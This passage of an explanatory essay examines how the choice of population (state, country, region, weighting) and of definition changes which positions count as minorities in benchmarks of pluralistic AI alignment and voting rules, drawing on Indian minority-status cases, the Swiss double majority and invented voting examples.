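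They also relied on two 1971 cases about Hindu colleges in Punjab, where Sikhs are the majority. The Court had accepted that Hindus could be a religious minority in the state, even though they are a large majority in India. English speakers in Quebec would also have qualified as a minority under this approach, but Hindus in Punjab would not have qualified under the Committee's test.

Justice Ruma Pal (2002), one of the eleven judges, disagreed in a separate opinion in the same case. She argued that a group needs protection from a particular law, so the reference population should depend on who made that law and where it applies. She would compare the group with the state's population for a state law and with the country's population for a national law.

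Pal gave the example of a law by Parliament making Hindi the compulsory language of instruction throughout India. Under the majority's rule, speakers of another language could challenge the law as a minority only in states where most people did not speak their language, even though it threatened their language in the other states too. Pal's rule would protect them in every state. It would also have made English speakers a minority in the Quebec case, because the province passed the law on signs.

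The majority answered that a minority "cannot have different meanings depending upon who is legislating". Pal's rule fits the purpose of protection better, because it compares a group with the people who can outvote it on the law in question. A fixed unit is more practical in one respect, since a college can know its status before anyone passes a law.

The unit in which a minority is counted can also be smaller than a state. In the 1950s, Kerala argued that a school's founders should have to be a minority in the school's own ward or town to qualify for protection, and the Court rejected the argument. Under that test, a small religious community concentrated in one neighbourhood would have lost its protection there because it was the local majority. The discussion groups used to test the Habermas Machine are an extreme case of a small unit, with at most five people each.

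### Hindus in states where they are few

The judgment concerned the right to run schools and colleges. The central government keeps a national list of religious minorities for welfare schemes and scholarships. It recognised Muslims, Christians, Sikhs, Buddhists and Parsis in 1993 and added Jains in 2014.

India's national list of minorities can include a group that is the majority in a particular state and omit one that is a minority there. In a petition described in The Indian Express' *As Owaisi takes on Rijiju over Muslim numbers, a key question*, Ashwini Upadhyay, a lawyer and member of the governing Bharatiya Janata Party, points out that Muslims make up 68.30% of Jammu and Kashmir and that Christians are the majority in Nagaland. Both groups are on the national list, but Hindus are not, although Upadhyay puts their share at 2.75% in Mizoram, 8.75% in Nagaland and 38.40% in Punjab.

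The petition also lists Manipur, where it puts the Hindu share at 31.39%. The 2011 census figure was actually 41.39%, just ahead of the Christian share, so Hindus were the state's largest religious group but less than half of its population. A court or benchmark designer who chooses the state as the unit still has to decide whether a minority is a group below one half or a group outnumbered by another.

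The Supreme Court has changed direction on the dispute. In December 2019 it dismissed an earlier petition by Upadhyay. Scroll.in quotes S. A. Bobde, then chief justice, as saying, "Religion must be construed as pan-India, not on political boundaries of states." This is hard to reconcile with the 2002 judgment, unless that judgment applies only to schools and colleges. *SC seeks Centre's response on plea to identify State-wise Minorities* (2020) reports that in August 2020 the Court asked the central government to respond to a new petition.

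The Indian government's position has also changed. The Wire reports that it told the Court that states could grant minority status to any religious or linguistic community, including Hindus. *Ashwini Kumar Upadhyay v. Union of India and Others* (2022), a Supreme Court of India order, refers to a government statement that a religious group with a majority in one state may be a minority in another. India Today NE's *Supreme Court grants final chance to states on minority identification* (2024) reports that the Court criticised the government's changing positions. In January 2024, the Court gave states that had not supplied data or a response six more weeks, after which they would have to pay 10,000 rupees.

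NDTV describes a petition by the Hindu spiritual leader Devkinandan Thakur that asks for minorities to be identified by an even smaller unit, the district. The Court has not settled the matter. The Supreme Court Observer's *State-Wise Grant of Minority Status*, last updated in August 2025, lists Upadhyay's case as pending, and The Indian Express also describes it as unresolved.

### A Swiss proposal that won the voters and lost the cantons

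A change to Switzerland's constitution needs a majority of the people who vote nationwide and a majority of the cantons, the 26 regions that make up the country. Each canton's vote goes to the side that wins there. Twenty cantons have one vote and six have half a vote, so a proposal needs at least 12 of the 23 votes.

In November 2020, the Swiss voted on the Responsible Business Initiative, which would have made companies based in Switzerland liable for human rights abuses and environmental damage by businesses they control abroad. About 50.7% of voters supported it, but it won only 8.5 of the 23 cantonal votes and failed.

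A benchmark that counted voters would label opposition to the proposal as the minority position, with 49.3%, and record a minority victory. If it counted cantonal votes instead, the minority position would be support, with 37%, and the same result would be an ordinary majority decision.

The two counts can diverge because cantons differ greatly in size. Zurich has about 40 times as many residents as Uri, but each has one vote. The counts can also diverge when all cantons are the same size. Suppose three cantons have 100 voters each, and a proposal gets 80 votes in the first and 45 in each of the others. It wins 170 of 300 votes, or 57%, but loses two of the three cantons, because winning a canton by a large margin counts for no more than winning it narrowly.

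The rule also protects only opponents of change. A proposal that wins 15 cantonal votes but only 49% of the voters still fails. For people in small cantons who want to amend the constitution, the rule adds a second requirement and gives them no extra power to pass anything. In a benchmark, this kind of rule would help a minority position that favours the existing arrangement and could hurt one that doesn't.

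### Pooling two regions

An invented example makes it possible to compare the different counts. One region has 90 million people, of whom 20% hold a view. Another has 10 million people, of whom 80% hold it. The number of holders is

0.2 × 90 million + 0.8 × 10 million = 18 million + 8 million = 26 million,

which is 26% of the combined population of 100 million. If a minority position is one with a share below one half, the three ways of counting give these labels:

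| Population counted | Share holding the view | People with the minority position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both regions, equal weight per person | 26% | All 26 million holders |
| Both regions, equal weight per region | 50% | Nobody |
| Each region separately | 20% and 80% | 18 million holders in the larger region and 2 million opponents in the smaller one |

If the minority is defined within each region instead of globally, the 8 million people in the smaller region who hold the position are no longer labeled a minority, and the 2 million who oppose it are. Nobody's label changes in the larger region.

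A benchmark that used the global count could therefore credit a summariser for preserving the view in the smaller region, where the view would win any vote. It would not check whether the summariser had left out the position of the 2 million local opponents, because 74% of the combined population holds that position.

The result also depends on the threshold. If a minority position must have a share below a quarter, nobody holds one by the global count, because 26% is just above the threshold. By the local counts, the same 20 million people still do. If the smaller region had 8 million people and the larger one 92 million, the global share would be 24.8%, and all holders in both regions would then have a minority position by the global count.

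Equal weight per region has a different weakness, which is that the result depends on where the borders are. If the larger region split into three countries of 30 million people, each with the same 20% share, the average over the four countries would be

(20% + 20% + 20% + 80%) / 4 = 35%.

The view would become a minority position even though nobody had moved or changed their mind.

### The population behind AI preference data

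Designers of AI datasets make the same choice when they decide how to report answers. GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions from cross-national surveys, reports the distribution of opinion in each country, so researchers can compare a language model's answers with a particular country's. The dataset treats the country as the unit, as the UN Committee did. A Canadian total on a question about language policy would not show how opinion in Quebec differed from opinion in the rest of Canada.

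Country-level figures can still reveal errors that a global figure would hide. In the two-region example, a model that always gave the view a 26% share would match the pooled population, but it would be 6 percentage points too high for the larger region and 54 points too low for the smaller one. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose an answer 80% and 20% of the time, and a model predicts 20% and 80%. The pooled error is zero because both the people and the model average 50%, although the model is off by 60 points for each group.

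Wu and Bodhwani divide the human reference, their term for the people whose judgments define success, into three kinds: an undivided population, countries or regions, and demographic subgroups. A national sample counts as an undivided population if researchers do not compare it with other countries or divide it by region. The survey classifies 29 papers, some more than once. Of the 38 resulting entries, 17 use countries or regions, 14 use subgroups and 7 use an undivided population.

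All four entries on covering a range of views use an undivided population, so they can miss local majorities. Suppose 60% of a country of 10 million people hold a position that nobody holds in a neighbouring country of 90 million. Across both countries, the position has 6% support. If a coverage test included only positions with at least 10% support, a model could pass while leaving out the position that most people in the smaller country hold.

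Smaller units would close this gap only if researchers had enough data. A representative sample of 2,000 Indians would include about two people from Mizoram, too few to estimate opinion in the state, let alone among its Hindu minority. With 20 respondents from a region and a true share of 60%, the standard error would be about 11 points, so the region's majority could easily appear as a minority in the survey. Wu and Bodhwani therefore consider finer groups useful only when there is enough data to estimate each one separately. They add that designers cannot just sum overlapping groups, such as women and Hindus, because some people would be counted twice.

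The Community Alignment dataset, released in 2025, contains nearly 200,000 comparisons of AI answers by people in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. If a developer pools the comparisons, each country's weight is its share of the data. This gives countries equal weight only if each supplied a fifth of the comparisons, and gives people equal weight only if the number from each country was proportional to its population.

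The two standards would give very different labels. India has roughly 68% of the five countries' combined population. Suppose three quarters of Indians prefer one kind of answer and nobody in the other four countries does. That preference would be the majority position if each person had equal weight, with a share of 51% (0.75 × 68%), but a minority position if each country did, with a share of 15% (75% / 5). Under equal weight per country, an Italian would count for about 25 times as much as an Indian.

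When each person has equal weight, preferences in small countries therefore tend to count as minority positions, even when nearly everyone there shares them. When each country has equal weight, a preference common in several small countries can stop counting as a minority position, and one that most people hold can start to. Under either weighting, identifying the people who are outnumbered within their own country requires a separate count for each country.

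Pal's rule can help choose between these counts. If a developer trains one reward model for users in all five countries, the relevant population is everyone the model will serve, because a preference outvoted in training is overridden in every country. If the developer trains a separate version for Italy, the relevant population is Italians, and a preference most of them share no longer needs protection from being outvoted by Indian or American raters.

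## One population scored under every definition

The cases so far differ in their people, procedures and survival measures, so this section uses an invented population to show how much the definition alone changes a verdict. Suppose 100 people, 70 in the North and 30 in the South, vote on four proposed changes. Proposal A would repaint the buses, B would rename the main square, C would close a clinic that 15 people depend on, and D would abolish a holiday that is popular mainly in the South. The holders in this example are the people who oppose each change, and a benchmark tests how they fare.

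| Proposal | Holders (North + South) | Intensity, holders / others | Stakes, holders / others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 (14 + 6) | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| B | 30 (21 + 9) | 9 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| C | 15 (11 + 4) | 3 / 3 | 10 / 1 |
| D | 34 (10 + 24) | 4 / 4 | 1 / 1 |

Intensity runs from 0 to 10, and we assume that a given score means the same for everyone. The holders of C feel no more strongly than anyone else, perhaps because they haven't yet needed the clinic this year.

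### Five rules and their results

- Under majority vote, all four changes pass and the holders win nothing. The proportional veto core would give the same results, because with two equally weighted options only a coalition of more than half can block one.
- Summed intensity adds up how strongly each side feels. The holders of B win by 270 to 210. The holders of A lose by 40 to 160, those of C by 45 to 255, and those of D by 136 to 264.
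- A stakes-weighted vote gives each person as many votes as they have units at stake. Only the holders of C win, by 150 to 85.
- The two-region rule passes a change only if most people in both regions support it. D wins the North by 60 to 10 but loses the South by 6 to 24, so the holiday stays. The other three changes pass.
- A lottery lets each side win with a probability equal to its share, so the holders of A have a 20% chance.

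The next table shows the share of labelled minorities that prevail under each rule. The letters in the headings are the positions that each definition labels as minorities. The lottery's figures are averages over many draws.

| Rule | Share under 50% (A, B, C, D) | Share under 25% (A, C) | At least twice the other side's intensity (B) | At least twice the other side's stakes (C) | Local majority (D) |
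| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Summed intensity | 25% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Stakes-weighted vote | 25% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Two-region rule | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Lottery | 24.75% | 17.5% | 30% | 15% | 34% |

If every position held by less than half the population counts as a minority position, the three special rules tie at one in four, and the lottery is only a quarter of a percentage point behind. The score doesn't show that each of the three rescues a different group. The rules tie only because the benchmark counts positions. If it counted holders, the two-region rule would lead with 34 of the 99 places on the losing side of a headcount, followed by summed intensity with 30 and the stakes-weighted vote with 15.

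A threshold of 25% puts the stakes-weighted vote ahead, although that rule takes no account of how small a group is. It does well because C happens to be both small and heavily affected. In general, holders with a share *s* win a weighted vote if their average weight exceeds the other side's by a factor of more than

(1 − *s*) / *s*.

For a group of 25%, the factor is 3, and the holders of B care exactly three times as much as their neighbours. With 24 holders instead of 30, B would fall below the threshold and lose 216 to 228. C needs a factor of about 5.7 and has 10. If each of its holders had stakes of 5, C would lose 75 to 85, and the stakes-weighted vote would score zero in this column too.

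Raising the threshold to a third would change the ranking again. It would label A, B and C but miss D by less than a percentage point. Summed intensity and the stakes-weighted vote would then tie at one in three, and the two-region rule would score zero.

Like its Swiss counterpart, the two-region rule helps only opponents of change. If each minority were proposing the change instead, the rule would score zero in every column, while the other four rows would stay the same.

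### What the lottery's scores conceal

The lottery is the only rule that never scores zero, but its scores are averages. In a single round of four separate draws, the chance that all the holders lose is 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.66, or 31%.

A lottery over people also ignores how much each side has to lose. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a lottery can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare. The worst case is a small group with a very strong preference against a large majority with a weak one. C is a mild version of this. If welfare is the total stakes of the winning side, the lottery produces 0.15 × 150 + 0.85 × 85, or about 95 on average, while a coin toss would average 117.5.

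Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving cars and chatbot answers, where the lottery lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare. But someone building a benchmark for minority protection would presumably look for cases like C.

*Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) describes voters who split evenly between two favourites. Each half strongly dislikes the other half's favourite but likes a third option, a compromise, almost as much as its own favourite. A lottery over first choices never picks the compromise.

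Models trained on human feedback may belong in either the lottery's row or the majority's. In the nearly even split that Kim and colleagues describe, the trained model always sides with the majority. But Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the same kind of training has the same average effect on welfare as following the choice of a rater drawn at random for each question.

The two results rest on different assumptions about how the finished model chooses its answers. Kim and colleagues assume that it maximises the learned reward, while Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that it gives each answer with the probability the reward model predicts. The second result also requires the same mix of questions in training and in use. On proposal B, the first model would never choose the holders' side, while the second would choose it about 30% of the time if raters always chose the side they preferred.

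### A definition that shares a quantity with a rule

A different rule scores best in each of the last three columns because each winning rule decides by what the benchmark uses to pick out minorities in that column. Summed intensity does best when minorities are defined by intensity, and the same goes for stakes and regional majorities. A perfect score in one of these columns is therefore little evidence that the rule is good, since it mostly confirms that the rule responds to the quantity the designer used for the label.

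The advantage is not always a guarantee. A position qualifies for the intensity column if its holders care twice as much as the other side, but at exactly twice the intensity they win only if they make up more than a third of the population. If B had 30 holders at an intensity of 6, it would still qualify but lose by 180 to 210. By contrast, the two-region rule lets any local majority block a change it opposes, so the rule will score 100% in its own column whatever the numbers.

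Replacing the labels with a measure of overall welfare shifts the circularity to the choice of welfare function. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) proposes several kinds of benchmark for systems that serve people with conflicting values. One estimates each person's benefit and combines the results with a chosen welfare function, so a rule that maximises the same function will score highest. The paper warns that majoritarian functions can permit a tyranny of the majority and that utilitarian ones, which add up benefits, can give fanatics too much influence.

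One family of functions in the paper has a setting, *α*, for how much inequality matters. If *uᵢ* is person *i*'s benefit and *n* is the number of people, the function is

*w* = ((1/*n*) Σ *uᵢ*^(1−*α*))^(1/(1−*α*)).

At *α* = 0 this is the ordinary average, at *α* = 1 it is the geometric mean, and as *α* grows it approaches the benefit of the worst-off person. Suppose B had only 20 holders, and each person gets a benefit of 10 if their side wins and 10 minus their intensity if it loses. If the square gets its new name, 80 people get 10 and 20 get 1. If it keeps the old one, 20 people get 10 and 80 get 7.

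| Setting | New name | Old name | Better result for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *α* = 0 | 8.2 | 7.6 | the majority |
| *α* = 1 | 6.3 | 7.5 | the holders |
| *α* very large | 1 | 7 | the holders |

The designer's choice of *α* settles whether the holders should have won, much as the choice of label did in the first two columns.

Another approach is to ask what a voting rule guarantees to any group of a given size, without first labelling a group as a minority. *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (2018) compares rules by the smallest share of voters that can be sure of electing one of their favourites, and by the smallest share that can veto each candidate they like least. It finds that the Borda count gives majorities relatively little power and minorities a strong veto.

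This still makes share the quantity that matters. A measure of this kind would barely distinguish the two-region rule from majority vote in the invented population, so the protection that D receives would have little effect on the score. Under the two-region rule, a group needs 49 members to be sure of blocking a change wherever they live, compared with 50 under majority vote if a tie blocks it. Fifteen opponents are enough if they all live in the South, but 48 can fail if 34 live in the North and 14 in the South.

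### The rule that would win every column

Unanimity, a sixth rule under which a change passes only if nobody objects, would score 100% under all five definitions. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a theory of when decisions have the authorisation of those they affect, points out that unanimity gives everyone with any stake a veto, so the size of the stake no longer matters.

Unanimity would also keep the old bus colour for 20 people who care no more than the other 80 and have no more at stake. The first two columns of the table count this as a success because the table measures only how often minorities win. To show this drawback, a benchmark would have to report how often a position won without meeting the definition, or how much the other side lost. Under the intensity definition, for example, A, B, C and D all win with unanimity, while only B wins with summed intensity.

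### When the holders of A exaggerate

Suppose the 20 people who oppose repainting the buses report an intensity of 10 instead of 2. Under summed intensity, they win by 200 to 160, and any intensity above 8 would have been enough. The table shows how this changes the scores of the summed-intensity rule, and what happens if everybody does the same on every proposal.

| Measure | Honest reports | Holders of A report 10 | Everyone reports 10 |
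| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share under 50% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Share under 25% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Twice the reported intensity | 100% | 100% | no position qualifies |
| Twice the stakes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Local majority | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| True intensity of the winning sides, added up | 949 | 829 | 889 |

The rule's score doubles under the first definition and rises from zero to 50% under the second, equal to the stakes-weighted vote's score. A benchmark that rewarded these higher scores would therefore reward the exaggeration, even though the total true intensity of the people who got their way falls from 949 to 829, below the 889 that an ordinary majority vote would have produced.

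The intensity column hides the problem in a different way. If the benchmark bases its labels on reported intensity, A now counts as an intense minority and wins, so the rule keeps its perfect score. The lottery's score in that column drops from 30% to 25%, although its procedure and results have not changed.

Other voters have the same incentive. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) presents an impossibility theorem for voting procedures without payments. Efficiency in the paper's sense requires maximising a weighted sum of people's benefits, which gives voters a reason to overstate their benefits. If everyone reports 10, intensity cancels out and the count becomes a majority vote.

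*Preference Intensity Representation* examines when this happens in large elections. For rules that add up scores, it looks at the extremal ballots, which express a preference and aren't a blend of other available ballots. Two rules with the same extremal ballots, apart from scale, are equivalent in a large election when people vote strategically. When voters score two options from 0 to 10, the extremal ballots give 10 to one and 0 to the other, which matches a plain vote apart from scale. The equivalence does not hold for small electorates, and 100 voters may be too few.

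The other four rules leave the holders of A nothing to gain from a false intensity report. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody can benefit from lying under any procedure that meets these conditions:

1. It records only which side each person takes on each question.
2. Extra votes for a side never make that side less likely to win.
3. It follows a unanimous vote.

Majority vote, the two-region rule and the lottery all qualify, as does the stakes-weighted vote, provided someone fixes the weights beforehand. Brighouse and Fleurbaey likewise consider weighted voting no easier to manipulate than majority rule once the weights are set. But if people reported their own stakes, the holders of A could each claim 5 and win by 100 to 80. *The Axiom of Consent* lists strategic reporting among several problems with measuring stakes, and treats stakes as inputs that the designer must declare.

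A procedure that records only which side each person takes prevents people from exaggerating how strongly they feel, but it also treats B the same as a proposal on which everyone feels equally strongly. Vote budgets like those on the California ballots are a compromise between limiting exaggeration and measuring intensity.

Language-model training faces a similar trade-off. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that raters can gain by misreporting under existing methods, including the max-min rule, which protects the group with the lowest reward. For another method, which maximises average welfare, they construct a case in which a single rater ruins the result by overstating a preference about a feature nobody actually cares about. They also prove that, without further assumptions, any method that removes the incentive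 to lie can fall to 1/*k* of the best possible welfare, where *k* is the number of raters (1% with 100 raters).

Scores can also be wrong when everyone answers honestly. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) shows that averaging ratings can reverse the true preference, because people have to fit their feelings into a few categories. Suppose intensity on B ran from 0 to 5, with a true value of 5 for each of the 30 holders and 2.1 for each of the other 70. The holders would lead by 150 to 147. If people could enter only whole numbers and everyone rounded up, the holders would lose by 150 to 210.

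### What a reader needs to redo the table

To apply the five rules and five definitions, a reader would need only eight numbers for each position: the number of people on each side in each region (four numbers), the total intensity on each side (two) and the total stakes on each side (two). A benchmark would have to publish these and state which side wants the change. For B, the eight numbers are 21 and 9 holders, 49 and 21 others, intensities of 270 and 210, and stakes of 30 and 70. A reader could use them to reproduce B's entries under every rule, change a threshold or replace one definition with another.

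The totals would not be enough to compute the welfare function with the setting *α*, which requires each person's benefit. A reader who suspects exaggeration would also want to see the individual reports and the wording of the question, and to know whether the respondents were aware that their answers would affect the outcome. The benchmark would also have to include who set the stakes and how.

Designers who let people label themselves should also publish the question they asked. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* asked respondents whether they differed from most people in the United States. If the 24 Southerners who oppose D compared themselves with their neighbours instead, they might all say they were in the majority, and a benchmark based on self-reports would miss most of D's opponents.

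Many benchmarks leave out more basic information. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024. About 78% defined what they were measuring, and the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues recommend that designers give a precise definition, say what it excludes and measure its components separately.

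Uncertainty matters a great deal when a definition labels few positions as minority positions. In the invented population, three of the five columns contain only one position, so under every rule except the lottery, a single result determines whether the score is 0% or 100%. A benchmark should publish the result for each position along with the average. For a lottery, it should publish both the probabilities and the draws.

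The benchmark should also publish every column. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* recommends reporting all the objectives and ranking first every system that no other system beats on one objective while at least matching it on the rest. By that standard, the four rules other than majority vote share first place. Averaging the five columns would make the stakes-weighted vote the sole winner with 35%, ahead of summed intensity and the two-region rule at 25% each and the lottery at about 24%. The stakes-weighted vote would lead only because C counts in three columns, while B and D count in two each.
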